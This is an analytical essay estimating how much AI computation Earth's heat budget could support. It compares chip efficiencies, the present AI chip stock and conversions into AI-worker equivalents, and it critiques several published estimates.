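Calculations whose steps depend on one another take longer on slower devices, and adding hardware increases communication delay because signals must travel farther. AI is slowed less than many other uses because its work divides well among parallel devices. Thornton nevertheless expects adiabatic logic to be better suited to repetitive calculations inside larger systems than to general-purpose processors.

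Even a frictionless computer would accumulate errors. Earley describes a hypothetical machine that computes with colliding billiard balls. Bennett calculated that the shifting gravity of turbulent gas around nearby stars would scramble the balls' paths within a few hundred collisions. Correcting an error means discarding information, which dissipates at least the Landauer minimum for each bit. If one operation in a million went wrong and each repair erased 1,000 bits, error correction would dissipate at least a thousandth of the Landauer minimum per operation. Present hardware uses far more energy than this, but adding more devices does not lower the limit.

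### Results from reversible chips

Engineers have been building adiabatic CMOS for over thirty years. *Reversible Computing with Fast, Fully Static, Fully Adiabatic CMOS* (2020) credits Younis and Knight with showing in 1993 that reversible computing could run on fully adiabatic CMOS. DeBenedictis counts about a dozen research programs that have made test chips since then. Many of the chips worked as expected, but none led to designs complex enough for commercial use.

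The main recent result comes from Vaire's test chip, Ice River. Science News' *This experimental computer chip reuses energy* reports that in an August 2025 test it used around 30% less energy than a regular chip doing the same computation. According to Frank, who now works at Vaire, it is the first chip to combine reversible logic with an on-chip power supply that recycles energy.

Before the chip arrived, Clarke's *Vaire tips ‘reversible computing’ circuit that recycles 50% of energy* reported that simulations predicted a 50% saving. Quantum Zeitgeist's *Vaire A British Startup Validates Reversible Computing*, which summarizes an EE Times report, gives separate results for two circuits on the chip at 500 MHz. Vaire's long-term goal is much higher, an AI processor approaching 4,000 times better energy efficiency, according to eeNews Europe's *Vaire co-founders discuss adiabatic reversible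 computing*.

| Figure for Vaire's technology | Basis | Improvement factor | Energy saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adder | Measured by Vaire | 1.41 | 29% |
| Array of capacitors | Measured by Vaire | 1.77 | 44% |
| First test chip | Simulated | 2 | 50% |
| Future AI processor | Company goal | almost 4,000 | over 99.9% |

The adder's result agrees with the 30% in Science News and is more relevant than the capacitor array's, because the array does no computing. Quantum Zeitgeist is a weak source for the details. One of its headings gives the factor of 1.77 as "177 fold", and it dates the announcement to March 2025, before the August test. Vaire claimed that it could halve the electricity for many computations, but nobody had independently verified this when Kahn (2025) reported it in May.

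Even if the 30% saving is accurate, it is weak evidence of what AI chips could save. Vaire used a 22-nanometre manufacturing process, far less advanced than those used for leading processors, and Clarke reports that the company deliberately kept the logic simple, with only adders and shift registers. The saving is also smaller than the difference between successive generations of ordinary chips in many formats. DeBenedictis told Science News that Vaire is "much closer" than anyone before to a useful reversible chip, but that scaling up and reusing more energy will be a challenge.

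Superconducting circuits can also use adiabatic switching. Thornton mentions the adiabatic quantum-flux-parametron, a logic device made from superconducting junctions, as the adiabatic technology with the best-developed open design software. Energy figures for such devices must include refrigeration to be used in the heat-limited bound.

### Analog, optical and thermodynamic computing

Analog chips represent numbers as continuous voltages or currents and can multiply and add them with very few components. However, each extra bit of precision requires distinguishing voltage steps half as large relative to the full signal, which takes about four times the signal energy when thermal noise sets the limit. Analog computing is therefore most promising for numbers with few bits. Converting results to digital form also uses energy.

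Optical computers calculate with light. A photon at the common telecommunications wavelength of 1,550 nanometres carries 1.3 × 10⁻¹⁹ J, or 45 times the Landauer minimum for one bit at room temperature. One light signal can add up the results of many multiplications before it reaches a detector, so the energy per operation can be lower than that of one photon. Lasers, detectors and converters use additional energy.

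Thermodynamic computers use thermal noise to draw random samples, which some AI methods need in large numbers. This avoids the energy needed to suppress noise, but their output can't be counted directly in floating-point operations. A fair comparison with ordinary chips would use the total energy each system needs to do the same task equally well, including the energy for memory and conversion to digital form.

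## Calculating the bound in operations per second

Multiplying the power in watts by the operations per joule gives the operations per second. With 75 TW, chips as efficient as Nvidia's H100 could perform about 10²⁶ FP16 operations per second. Chips at the CMOS limit could perform about 2 × 10²⁸ FP16 operations per second, or 3.5 × 10²⁹ in FP4. Landauer's principle sets a ceiling of about 2 × 10³³ 8-bit operations per second.

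| Chips | Format | Operations per joule | Per second at 75 TW | Per second at 500 TW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 (2022) | FP16 | 1.4 × 10¹² | 1.1 × 10²⁶ | 7.0 × 10²⁶ |
| Rubin (2026) | FP16 | 1.7 × 10¹² | 1.3 × 10²⁶ | 8.5 × 10²⁶ |
| Rubin (2026) | FP8 | 7.6 × 10¹² | 5.7 × 10²⁶ | 3.8 × 10²⁷ |
| Rubin (2026) | FP4 | 1.5 × 10¹³ | 1.1 × 10²⁷ | 7.5 × 10²⁷ |
| CMOS limit | FP16 | 2.9 × 10¹⁴ | 2.2 × 10²⁸ | 1.5 × 10²⁹ |
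| CMOS limit | FP4 | 4.7 × 10¹⁵ | 3.5 × 10²⁹ | 2.4 × 10³⁰ |
| Landauer-based ceiling | 8-bit | 3 × 10¹⁹ | 2.3 × 10³³ | 1.5 × 10³⁴ |

The 500 TW column shows the result without the corrections for compute share, heat multiplier and facility overhead. Chips could still receive that much power within the budget if the electricity came from solar panels on fairly dark ground. With half the budget and a heat multiplier of 0.45, computing would get about 500 TW.

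Rows are directly comparable only if they use the same number format. In 8-bit operations, the CMOS limit is about 1.2 × 10¹⁵ per joule, and the Landauer-based ceiling is about 25,000 times higher. The rows for existing chips use peak ratings, so their FP16 totals are higher than the running example's 7.5 × 10²⁵ operations per second.

### The present stock of AI computing

The usual unit for the world's stock of AI chips is the H100-equivalent. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* calculates it by dividing a chip's peak dense 8-bit operations per second by the H100's, so Google's TPUv7 counts as about 2.3. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* rates the H100 at 1,979 trillion FP8 operations per second.

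Epoch AI estimates that chipmakers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, of which about 16 million were operating. The 20 million could perform 4 × 10²² 8-bit operations per second at their peak. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) gives a similar total of 17.1 million.

By mid-2026, the stock had probably reached about 30 million H100-equivalents, or 6 × 10²² operations per second. It tripled during 2025, which implies about 11.5 million in the middle of that year if growth was steady. Li finds in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that 8-bit capacity grew 2.6-fold over the following twelve months.

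| 8-bit computing | Operations per second | Multiple of mid-2026 stock |
|---|---|---|
| AI chips sold by mid-2026 | 6 × 10²² | 1 |
| 75 TW with Rubin chips | 5.7 × 10²⁶ | 10,000 |
| 75 TW at the CMOS limit | 9 × 10²⁸ | 1.5 million |
| 75 TW at the Landauer-based ceiling | 2.3 × 10³³ | 40 billion |

Epoch AI's estimates of chip sales are typically uncertain by a factor of about 1.5 either way. They cover the five largest designers of AI chips and include chips not yet installed. The stock is also growing quickly. *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (You) finds that the computing power sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. In the third quarter of 2026, Broadcom shipped Google TPU chips equivalent to 2 million H100s, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*.

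Some reports count chips instead of H100-equivalents. *The impending, inescapable deluge of artificial intelligence*, by Satariano, Mozur and colleagues, puts the number of AI chips in data centers at about 20 million in August 2026. This is compatible with 30 million H100-equivalents if the average chip is 1.5 times as fast as an H100.

Epoch AI also estimates that running all the AI chips sold through 2025 at full power would take about 30 GW. Even if fission plants supplied all of it, the heat would be 90 GW, or about 0.02% of the 500 TW budget. Data centers in the running example draw 83 TW, about 2,800 times the chips' 30 GW. Multiplying the chips' combined computing capacity by that factor gives 1.1 × 10²⁶ 8-bit operations per second.

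Chip ratings alone give a figure more than twice as high. The 30 GW includes a multiplier of 2.5 for servers, networking, cooling and other equipment, so the chips account for 12 GW. They therefore perform 3.3 × 10¹² operations per joule, or 2.5 × 10²⁶ operations per second at 75 TW. The figures differ because a facility overhead of 1.1 leaves out most of the equipment inside the computers. Ostrovsky (2026), in *What you need to know about AI energy use*, likewise says that less than half of an AI data center's power goes to the chips. For complete computers of today's design, the totals based on chip ratings should therefore be roughly halved.

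### How to carry the uncertainty

Most factors in the central formula are uncertain by a ratio, such as "within a factor of five", so it makes sense to put their ranges on a logarithmic scale. Multiplying the factors then becomes adding their logarithms. If the errors are independent, their spreads combine as

total spread = √(a² + b² + c² + …),

where each spread is a standard deviation in orders of magnitude (factors of ten). For a range in which every factor of ten is equally likely, the spread is log₁₀(high ÷ low) ÷ √12.

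| Factor | Range | Spread | Share of total variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tolerable warming | 0.1–3 K | 0.43 | 21% |
| Climate response | 500–800 TW per kelvin | 0.10 | 1% |
| Compute share | 0.1–0.9 | 0.28 | 9% |
| Heat multiplier | 0.25–3 | 0.31 | 11% |
| Facility overhead | 1.1–1.52 | 0.04 | under 1% |
| CMOS limit in FP4 | Factor of five either way | 0.70 | 57% |

The ranges for the climate response and the CMOS limit already extend about one standard deviation either way, so the standard deviation of each is half the width of its range. The total standard deviation is 0.93 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 8. At the logarithmic midpoints of the ranges, 93 TW reaches the chips, which is fairly close to the running example. The chips would perform 4.4 × 10²⁹ FP4 operations per second. The range within one standard deviation is 5 × 10²⁸ to 4 × 10³⁰.

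The CMOS limit is the largest source of variance because squaring the spreads gives the largest one the most weight. A better estimate of facility overhead would hardly change the result. For present chips, whose ratings are much better known, the largest source is the choice of tolerable warming, which accounts for half of the remaining variance.

Warming, compute share and power source are partly matters of choice, so it is often clearer to fix them and report the result for each choice. Fixing them in the running example leaves only the climate response, facility overhead and CMOS limit uncertain. The total at the CMOS limit is 3.5 × 10²⁹ FP4 operations per second, within a factor of about five either way.

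Multiplying all the worst cases together, and then all the best cases, gives a range of 1.1 TW to 7,900 TW for the power at the chips. This range greatly exaggerates the uncertainty, because each extreme requires every factor to be at the edge of its range at once. Combining the spreads instead gives an uncertainty of a factor of four in either direction.

The method understates the uncertainty when errors tend to occur together. Ho and colleagues found that letting the values for wires vary together widened the range of their estimate of the energy lost in wiring. In the heat calculation, a large heat budget and a low heat multiplier may not be possible together. With a budget of 2,000 TW, a compute share of 0.9 and a multiplier of 0.25, solar panels delivering 40 W/m² would have to cover 180 million km², more than Earth's total land area.

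The spread also can't show whether the model behind it is right. Frank and Edwards expect devices to improve only about tenfold. If chip design did not also improve, the FP16 limit would be about 20 times lower than the central estimate, almost two standard deviations away. Different technologies also need separate totals, because an average of the CMOS limit and the Landauer-based ceiling would describe neither.

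Even a wide range is more useful than a single number. For example, Ho and colleagues cite an earlier estimate that chips using 2005 technology could reach at most about 10¹⁰ 64-bit operations per joule. Because that estimate had no range, they could not tell whether later chips contradicted it.

### Forethought's hardware estimate in watts

Forethought estimates that computing could grow by about five orders of magnitude through producing more chips with energy captured on Earth. Better chips would add about two orders of magnitude with current technology, or about six if they approach Landauer's limit. These estimates are multiples of present computing, so comparing them with a heat budget requires converting them into watts and operations per second.

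The estimate assumes that data centers use 1–1.5% of the world's electricity and that AI accounts for 10–20% of that, or 0.1–0.3% of the total. World electricity use averages roughly 3.5 TW, so a 0.2% share is 7 GW. Forethought supposes that AI's share could grow 100-fold and that solar power on Earth could multiply energy capture by 3,000.

| Step | Power for AI | Operations per second |
|---|---|---|
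| AI in early 2025 | 7 GW | 7 × 10²² |
| AI's share of electricity grows 100-fold | 0.7 TW | 7 × 10²⁴ |
| Energy capture grows 3,000-fold | 2,100 TW | 2 × 10²⁸ |
| Chips improve 200-fold within CMOS | 2,100 TW | 4 × 10³⁰ |
| Chips reach the Landauer-based ceiling instead | 2,100 TW | 6 × 10³⁴ |

The starting value of 7 × 10²² operations per second is about five times too high, because it relies on Forethought's round figure of 10¹³ operations per joule. If the stock of AI chips tripled in 2025 to 20 million H100-equivalents, the stock at the end of 2024 could perform only about 1.3 × 10²² 8-bit operations per second. This error does not affect the last row, because the Landauer-based ceiling is an absolute number of operations per joule.

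The final power is 28 times the 75 TW in the running example, so the total at the Landauer-based ceiling is also 28 times as high. The table applies the 3,000-fold growth to electricity. If it applied instead to all 20 TW of present energy use and AI received 10–30% of the result, AI would have 6,000 to 18,000 TW.

Forethought's estimate is based on how much energy could be captured, not on how much heat Earth could tolerate. Fission plants supplying 2,100 TW of electricity would release 6,300 TW of heat, which would warm the planet by roughly 9 or 10 K. Supplying the same electricity with solar panels on ground that reflects 15% of sunlight would add about 525 TW of heat, slightly more than the 500 TW budget. To stay within computing's half of the budget, 250 TW, the heat multiplier would have to be below 0.12.

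Supplying 2,100 TW at 40 W/m² would also require about 52 million km² of panels, a third of all land. These problems do not contradict Forethought, which sets aside human constraints and describes its work as a rough research note, but they do mean that its five orders of magnitude cannot serve as a heat limit.

Forethought also estimates a large gain from software. This gain would increase the useful work done by each operation, so it does not belong in a total of operations per second.

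### DNA copying in the biosphere

For another comparison, the astrophysicist Greg Laughlin estimates in his blog post *the singularity* (2025) that Earth's biosphere performs about 3 × 10²⁹ bit operations per second by copying DNA. Life produces about 10¹⁸ grams of new wet biomass a year, or 10²⁷ new cells at a billionth of a gram each. Each new cell requires copying about a billion base pairs, the units of DNA, and Laughlin counts ten bit operations per base pair. The total is 10³⁷ bit operations a year, or 3 × 10²⁹ per second.

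The cell sizes are rough, but the estimate depends mainly on the amount of DNA per gram. Using the figures for the bacterium *E. coli*, which has about 4.6 million base pairs in a trillionth of a gram, would raise the total only about fivefold. The count of ten bit operations per base pair is more of a judgement. Copying DNA is a single fixed task, so the biosphere's operations cannot be used for general computation.

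Laughlin counts 100 bit operations for each 16-bit floating-point operation. By that conversion, 75 TW of H100-class chips would perform about 10²⁸ bit operations per second, a thirtieth of the biosphere's total. Chips at the CMOS limit would perform 2 × 10³⁰ per second on the same power, about seven times the biosphere's total.

About 100 TW passes through the world's vegetation. Dividing Laughlin's total by this power gives a rough efficiency of 3 × 10¹⁵ bit operations per joule, about 20 times the H100's figure, even though plants use most of their energy for other purposes.

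To compare planets of different sizes, Laughlin proposes the oklo, a unit equal to one bit operation per second per gram of a system's mass. He suggests a planet becomes interesting above 1 oklo. Earth's biosphere reaches about 50 oklo, and he puts all artificial computing in 2025 at 0.001. The running example with H100s comes to almost 2 oklo.

### The errors that change the result most

The most common errors all make the bound too high, so they do not cancel out. Some are larger than the uncertainty that remains after careful estimation, which is a factor of five or eight.

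| Error | Example | Effect on the total |
|---|---|---|
| Treating all sunlight as available | Using the sunlight reaching Earth as the heat budget | 350 times too high |
| Counting efficiency gains twice | Adding 40% a year to growth that already includes it, for ten years | 29 times too high |
| Mixing precisions | Using the FP4 limit as an FP16 figure | 16 times too high |
| Using processor power alone | Applying a chip's rating to the power of complete computers | About twice too high |
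| Using peak rates | Assuming that chips always run at their rated speed | Often twice too high or more |
| Using sparse rates | Counting operations that the chip skips | Twice too high |

**Sunlight.** About 173,000 TW of sunlight reaches Earth. Powering chips with all of it would give 2,300 times the computing of the running example, but clouds, air and the ground reflect part of it, and panels can convert only some of what they receive. Forethought's 3,000-fold growth, applied to 20 TW, would equal about a third of all the sunlight reaching Earth.

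Adding an efficiency gain to growth in H100-equivalents would count better chips twice, because that measure already includes them, unlike growth in power. For example, Epoch AI reports that OpenAI's data center power tripled in both 2024 and 2025, and that its computing power grew around fourfold a year once better chips were included.

It is a similar error to multiply a low-precision efficiency by a gain calculated for another format. Forethought takes 10¹³ operations per joule as today's figure and applies the 200-fold gain that Ho and colleagues calculated from the H100's FP16 rating. This gives about 2 × 10¹⁵ operations per joule, seven times the CMOS limit in FP16.

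Chips could improve 207-fold, but dividing the CMOS limit in FP4 by the H100's rating in FP16 gives 3,400-fold because the two figures use different precisions. Comparisons between computers have the same problem. Laughlin's post gives 1.742 × 10¹⁸ operations per second for El Capitan, the fastest supercomputer in the TOP500 ranking of June 2025, and about 2 × 10²⁶ operations over 100 days, or 2.3 × 10¹⁹ per second, for training a model like GPT-4.5. The training rate is 13 times as high, but the TOP500 measures 64-bit operations. If the work per operation grows with the square of the number of bits, each of these equals sixteen 16-bit operations and the two rates are about equal.

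Laughlin uses 2 × 10¹⁵ 16-bit operations per second for each H100, which is the sparse rating and twice the dense one. Because even dense ratings can mislead, Epoch AI built an index of how many requests from AI agents a chip can serve at once, accounting for memory and communication between chips. On this index, Nvidia's GB300 scores eight times as high as the H200, a far larger advantage than its peak 8-bit speed suggests. But when Epoch AI checked the index with the model Kimi K3, the GB300 delivered only about half the predicted output, according to *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT.

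## Converting operations into AI workers

With 75 TW, chips as efficient as Nvidia's H100 could do the thinking of roughly 100 billion people, if each AI worker needs as much computation as a common estimate of what the human brain performs. If each worker used only 20 W, as the brain does, the number would be about 4 trillion. An estimate based on the energy that coding agents use today is around 750 billion.

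These are AI-worker equivalents. One equivalent is the computing or power an AI system needs to do one person's cognitive work, under a stated conversion. It excludes physical work, which humanoid robots would do using the rest of the heat budget.

### Brain-equivalent computing

Carlsmith (2020), in *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes to Match the Human Brain*, thinks it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is enough to match the human brain's performance, given suitable software. He puts the probability that the brain's tasks require more than 10²¹ FLOP/s below 10%. He made the estimate for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) and consulted more than 30 experts.

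He relies most on a count of the signals between neurons. The brain has 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, the connections between neurons, and each passes on a signal about 0.1 to 1 times a second, for a total of 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ signals a second. At 1 to 100 operations per signal, that is 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. He assumes that learning fits within this range and that the brain's other signals, which are mostly slower or less precise, add little.

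His other methods give a much wider spread:

| Method | Calculation | FLOP/s for the whole brain |
|---|---|---|
| Signals between neurons | 1–100 operations per signal | 10¹³–10¹⁷ |
| Retina, simple model | 10⁹ calculations a second to detect edges and motion, scaled up 10³–10⁶ times | 10¹²–10¹⁵ |
| Retina, neural networks | 10¹³–10¹⁴ FLOP/s, scaled up in the same way | 10¹⁶–10²⁰ |
| Visual cortex | Image-recognition software, scaled up | 10¹³–3 × 10¹⁷ |
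| Communication | Ratio of data traffic to computing in supercomputers | 10¹⁶–3 × 10¹⁷ |
| Landauer's principle | Most 8-bit operations possible on 20 W | 10²¹ |

The visual cortex estimate depends heavily on how it is scaled to the whole brain. A program that recognizes ten images a second needs about 10¹⁰ FLOP/s. If human-level recognition took 100 times as much and used 0.1% of the brain, the whole brain would need 10¹⁰ × 100 ÷ 0.001 = 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. Carlsmith calls his values for these two factors "very made-up". He also warns that Landauer's principle does not set a strict upper limit here, because the brain need not erase bits the way ordinary floating-point operations do.

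At the H100's rated efficiency, the calculation is

1.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP/s ÷ 10¹⁵ FLOP/s = 1.1 × 10¹¹ workers.

A worker running on one H100 uses about 700 W. At the CMOS limit, the same 75 TW supports about 2 × 10¹³ workers in FP16, or 3.5 × 10¹⁴ in FP4, assuming that 4-bit operations are precise enough. Across Carlsmith's range of 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, each total could be up to 100 times larger or smaller. If a worker needed 10²¹ FLOP/s, H100-class chips could support only 110,000 workers.

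Carlsmith estimates how much computing would be enough, which may be more than the minimum. He compares this to counting the bricks in an old bridge, which doesn't show how few a bridge needs.

### The brain's own power

The brain runs on about 20 W, so

75 TW ÷ 20 W = 3.75 × 10¹² workers,

or about 450 for every person alive. This is Shulman's method, which assumes that AI becomes as efficient as the brain.

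How hard it would be to match the brain's energy efficiency depends on Carlsmith's estimate of the brain's computation. If the brain's work takes 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, a computer needs 5 × 10¹³ FLOP/J to do it on 20 W, which is 35 times the H100's FP16 rating and a sixth of the CMOS limit for FP16. If it takes 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, the computer needs 17 times the CMOS limit, so ordinary chips could not match the brain without better software.

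### Energy in actual use

The third conversion starts from the energy that AI systems use for real work. Language models read and write text as tokens, which are words or parts of words, so

watts per worker = tokens per workday × energy per token ÷ 24 hours.

Dividing by 24 hours gives the day's average power, which is what a heat budget limits. A system that works nonstop at human speed therefore counts as three workers with eight-hour days.

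The energy that leading models use per token is not public. Couch (2026), in *Electricity use of AI coding agents*, derived figures from an Epoch AI estimate that a query with about 100,000 input tokens and 530 output tokens takes 40 Wh. He assumed that energy per token is proportional to price, and the AI company Anthropic charges five times as much for output tokens as for input tokens. This gives 390 Wh per million input tokens and 1,950 Wh per million output tokens. He assumed that text the model has already processed and stored takes a tenth of the input figure.

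Couch calls this "napkin math", but it is roughly consistent with a separate estimate. At Anthropic's yearly revenue of about $10 billion, his figure for energy use per dollar implies 85 MW for running its models. An Epoch AI researcher estimated more than 80 MW.

Energy per token varies widely between systems. *A Systematic Characterization of LLM Inference on GPUs* (2025) reports a measured 1.72 J per generated token on a single A100 chip, or about 480 Wh per million tokens. *From Tokens to Watt-hours* (2026) calculates only 0.22 J per token for a model with 70 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). At two operations per parameter, that is 6.4 × 10¹¹ operations per joule, almost half the H100's FP16 rating, so the figure holds only if chips spend little time waiting for data. *Characterization of Request and Token Energy Costs for LLM Inference Workloads* (2026) finds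 that energy per token also depends on the length of the text and the number of requests a chip handles at once.

For coding agents, the computation used to read text matters most. In The Climate Brink's *The real energy use of agentic AI*, the climate scientist Zeke Hausfather analyzed eight weeks of his own work with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. His 1,138 prompts led to more than 14,000 calls to the model and 3.2 billion tokens. About 96% of these were stored text that the agent reread at each step, and only 0.4% were output. *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (2026) also finds that input tokens account for most of the cost.

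Hausfather's token counts come from exact logs, but he had to estimate the energy. His best estimate is 170 kWh, with a range of 70 to 330 kWh. Dividing by 3.2 billion tokens gives 53 Wh per million tokens of all kinds.

The number of tokens in a workday is even less certain. *AI energy forecasts may be missing large scale inference*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, first assumed 140 million tokens for eight hours of human work. Its author lowered this to about 10 million after seeing data on real work by Opus 4.7, an Anthropic model. With that figure, the steps are:

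- 10 million tokens × 53 Wh per million = 530 Wh per workday
- 530 Wh ÷ 24 hours = 22 W
- 22 W ÷ 1.1 for facility overhead = 20 W at the computers
- 75 TW ÷ 20 W = 3.7 × 10¹² workers

Other ways of measuring a workday show that the match with the brain's 20 W is a coincidence. Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* uses two. The first is based on the speed of human thought, around 380 words a minute, which comes to 240,000 tokens in eight hours. The second is based on software tasks from METR, an organization that tests AI systems. OpenAI's GPT-5 typically needed 100,000 to 1 million tokens for a task that takes a person an hour, or 0.8 to 8 million for a workday.

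The table applies Couch's 1,950 Wh per million tokens to these two counts, treating all the tokens as output. It also includes one developer's typical daily use of coding agents. *TokWatt* (Bahi 2026), a database of published energy estimates, puts this at 2,150 Wh, the midpoint of Couch's and Hausfather's figures.

| Measure of a workday | Energy per day | Average power at the computers | Workers on 75 TW |
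|---|---|---|---|
| Human thinking speed | 470 Wh | 18 W | 4.2 × 10¹² |
| Tokens in real agent work | 530 Wh | 20 W | 3.7 × 10¹² |
| A developer's use of agents | 2,150 Wh | 81 W | 9.2 × 10¹¹ |
| METR's software tasks | 1,600–16,000 Wh | 59–590 W | 1.3 × 10¹¹ to 1.3 × 10¹² |

The geometric mean of this range is about 100 W, which gives 7.5 × 10¹¹ workers, or 90 for every person alive. This estimate applies to current AI systems doing tasks they can already do. Bahi calls the agent figures the least certain in the database because they are based on two people's logs and estimated energy per token.

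### Why the conversions disagree

| Conversion | Power per worker | Workers on 75 TW |
|---|---|---|
| Brain-equivalent computing, H100 in FP16 | 700 W | 1.1 × 10¹¹ |
| Present energy use | about 100 W | 7.5 × 10¹¹ |
| The brain's power | 20 W | 3.8 × 10¹² |
| Brain-equivalent computing, CMOS limit in FP16 | 3.4 W | 2.2 × 10¹³ |
| Brain-equivalent computing, CMOS limit in FP4 | 0.2 W | 3.5 × 10¹⁴ |

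Today's AI systems use far fewer operations for a workday than Carlsmith's figure of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s implies. At that rate, eight hours take 2.9 × 10¹⁹ operations. GPT-5 needs an estimated 100 to 600 billion operations per token, so the 0.8 to 8 million tokens in METR's measure of a workday take 6 to 360 times fewer operations.

Epoch AI found a similar gap when it estimated how many digital workers OpenAI could run on its computers. Counting tokens gave about 7 million, with a 90% confidence interval of 400,000 to around 300 million, while dividing computing power by 10¹⁵ FLOP/s per worker gave about 100,000. Epoch AI describes the gap as around 500 times, but 7 million is only 70 times 100,000. Part of the gap arises because the second estimate assumes that each worker runs around the clock. Counting eight-hour days would triple the second estimate.

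**Memory traffic.** Present systems lose much of this advantage because their chips spend a lot of time and energy moving data. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* models the time for each step as the longer of the arithmetic time and the data-movement time. Couch estimates that output takes 7 J per token. With GPT-5's estimated operations per token, that gives at most 8.5 × 10¹⁰ operations per joule, a sixteenth of the H100's FP16 rating. The comparison is rough because the two estimates are for different models.

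The brain-equivalent conversion ignores this problem. It also applies the chip's rating to the power of the whole computer, so its totals for present hardware should be roughly halved. Memory can also directly limit the number of workers. Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* estimates that the memory shipped through 2027 could run 33 to 171 million agents at once with leading models, or billions with efficient open models.

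**Quality and supervision.** Couch's and Hausfather's logs record how much energy their agents used while a person chose the tasks and checked the results. The agents may have done less than one person's work, or much more. Heavy users' agents draw far more than 100 W. OpenAI's researchers use about $600 worth of tokens a day, and some use more than $7,000, according to ITPro's *OpenAI says some researchers are blowing through $7,000 in AI tokens*. At Couch's energy use per dollar, $600 a day corresponds to a continuous draw of nearly 2 kW.

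Failed attempts also use energy, so if a fifth of attempts succeed, each finished task takes, on average, five times the energy of one attempt. *AgentStop* (2026) reports about 3 Wh for each failed programming task with a small model on a consumer device. *SWEnergy* (2025) reports about 60 Wh per attempt for another agent system, which solved almost none of its tasks with either of two small models. Dividing a heat budget by energy per attempt would greatly overstate the number of tasks such a system could finish.

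**Speed and hours.** The same computing can run many slow workers or fewer fast ones. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario of rapid AI progress, projects that a leading company will run about a million copies of its AI at 50 times human thinking speed. If the work divides well, that equals 50 million workers at human speed. A person with a 40-hour week works less than a quarter of the time, so an AI running continuously at human speed does the work of about four people.

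None of the three conversions includes the computing needed to train the models. Epoch AI estimates that about 44% of OpenAI's computing goes to running models and the rest to training and experiments. If developers divided the 75 TW the same way, the number of workers would fall by more than half. A single training run, however, would take little of this capacity. At 1.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP/s, the full 75 TW could perform 10²⁹ operations in about 15 minutes, which is far more than any training run up to 2025 used.

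### How close the brain is to physical limits

If the brain is already close to the physical limit of efficiency, 20 W per worker is near the minimum, and ordinary computers could support at most about 4 trillion workers on 75 TW. Jacob Cannell argued for this view in the essay *Brain Efficiency: Much More Than You Wanted To Know*. His summary and several replies appear in *$250 prize for checking Jake Cannell's Brain Efficiency*, a forum post that offered money for reviews of his technical claims.

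Cannell starts from the premise that fast, reliable operations and wires need far more energy than the Landauer minimum. He considers reversible computing possible in theory but too large, slow and sensitive to noise to be practical. He concludes that the brain is near the limit for a practical 10 W computer and balances size, speed and energy reasonably well. He thinks computer chips are approaching the same limit.

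One critic doubts that the brain could be within a factor of 1,000 of the thermodynamic limit, because its signaling loses energy at every step. Passing on one signal takes about 10,000 molecules of neurotransmitter, which the cell then has to pump back, and thousands of ions also cross the cell's membrane.

Cannell replies that a synapse does much more than switch one bit. It stores the strength of a connection, multiplies the incoming signal by that strength, and adjusts the strength during learning. An analog device needs many charged particles to do this accurately despite noise. The critic answers that this still does not explain why a synapse needs 10,000 molecules.

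Dividing the brain's 20 W by Carlsmith's 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ signals a second gives 2 × 10⁻¹⁴ to 2 × 10⁻¹² J per signal, or 7 million to 700 million times the Landauer minimum. An FP4 operation at the modelled CMOS limit takes 2.1 × 10⁻¹⁶ J, so a chip at that limit could perform roughly 100 to 10,000 operations with the energy the brain uses for one signal. Carlsmith allows 1 to 100 operations per signal, so on these numbers chips could surpass the brain in energy efficiency.

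That comparison favours chips because the CMOS model assumes very short wires and leaves out main memory, where Cannell expects large losses. The brain avoids most memory traffic because it stores each connection's strength at the synapse that uses it. Cannell's argument is therefore strongest against conventional chips that keep memory and arithmetic apart. Even if he is right about hardware, a different method of thinking might need fewer operations than the brain does.

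Another objection is that synapses are imprecise. If they work to only about four bits, a digital system with slightly more precision might do better work on the same power. Cannell answers that AI chips have moved from 32 bits to 16 and then 8, and will probably end up near the brain's precision.

A third critic considers energy efficiency unimportant because a computer using 1,000 times the brain's power would cost less to run than a minimum-wage worker. At 20 kW and 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, its electricity would cost $1.60 an hour. Cannell replies that the world's entire power output, which he puts at less than 5 TW, could run only 250 million such machines. A heat limit strengthens his reply, because even 75 TW would support fewer than 4 billion of them, however cheap electricity became.

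### The Erasi equation

Stiefel and Coggan (2023), in *A Hard Energy Use Limit of Artificial Superintelligence*, argue that an AI far more intelligent than people would need more energy than industrial society has. They call their formula the Erasi equation, for "Energy Requirement of Artificial SuperIntelligence":

E<sub>ASI</sub> = E<sub>brain</sub> × f × G × s.

E<sub>brain</sub> is the brain's power, which they take as 12 W, and f is how many times more energy a computer needs than a brain for the same thinking. G is the number of people whose combined intelligence the AI must match. They use 8 million, assuming that 1% of humanity spends 10% of its time planning for society. Finally, s is the factor by which the AI must surpass people. They set it at 3 because a chimpanzee's brain is about a third the size of a human's.

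The result is 7.8 × 10²² W, hundreds of thousands of times all the sunlight that reaches Earth. A more optimistic estimate, which matches only one brain and assumes software 1,000 times as efficient, is about 10¹³ W (10 TW), roughly eight times the generating capacity of the United States.

Nearly all of this comes from f, which Stiefel and Coggan base on the Blue Brain Project's simulation of 10 million neurons of mouse cortex in biological detail. The simulation drew 270 kW and took more than eight hours to simulate one second of brain activity. They scale the power up to a human brain, which gives 2.7 GW, and then multiply by the slowdown.

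Their arithmetic contains two errors:

| Step | Published value | Corrected value |
|---|---|---|
| 2.7 GW ÷ 12 W | 9 × 10⁸ | 2.3 × 10⁸ |
| 8 hours per simulated second | 3 × 10⁵ | 2.9 × 10⁴ |
| Product, f | 2.7 × 10¹⁴ | 6.5 × 10¹² |

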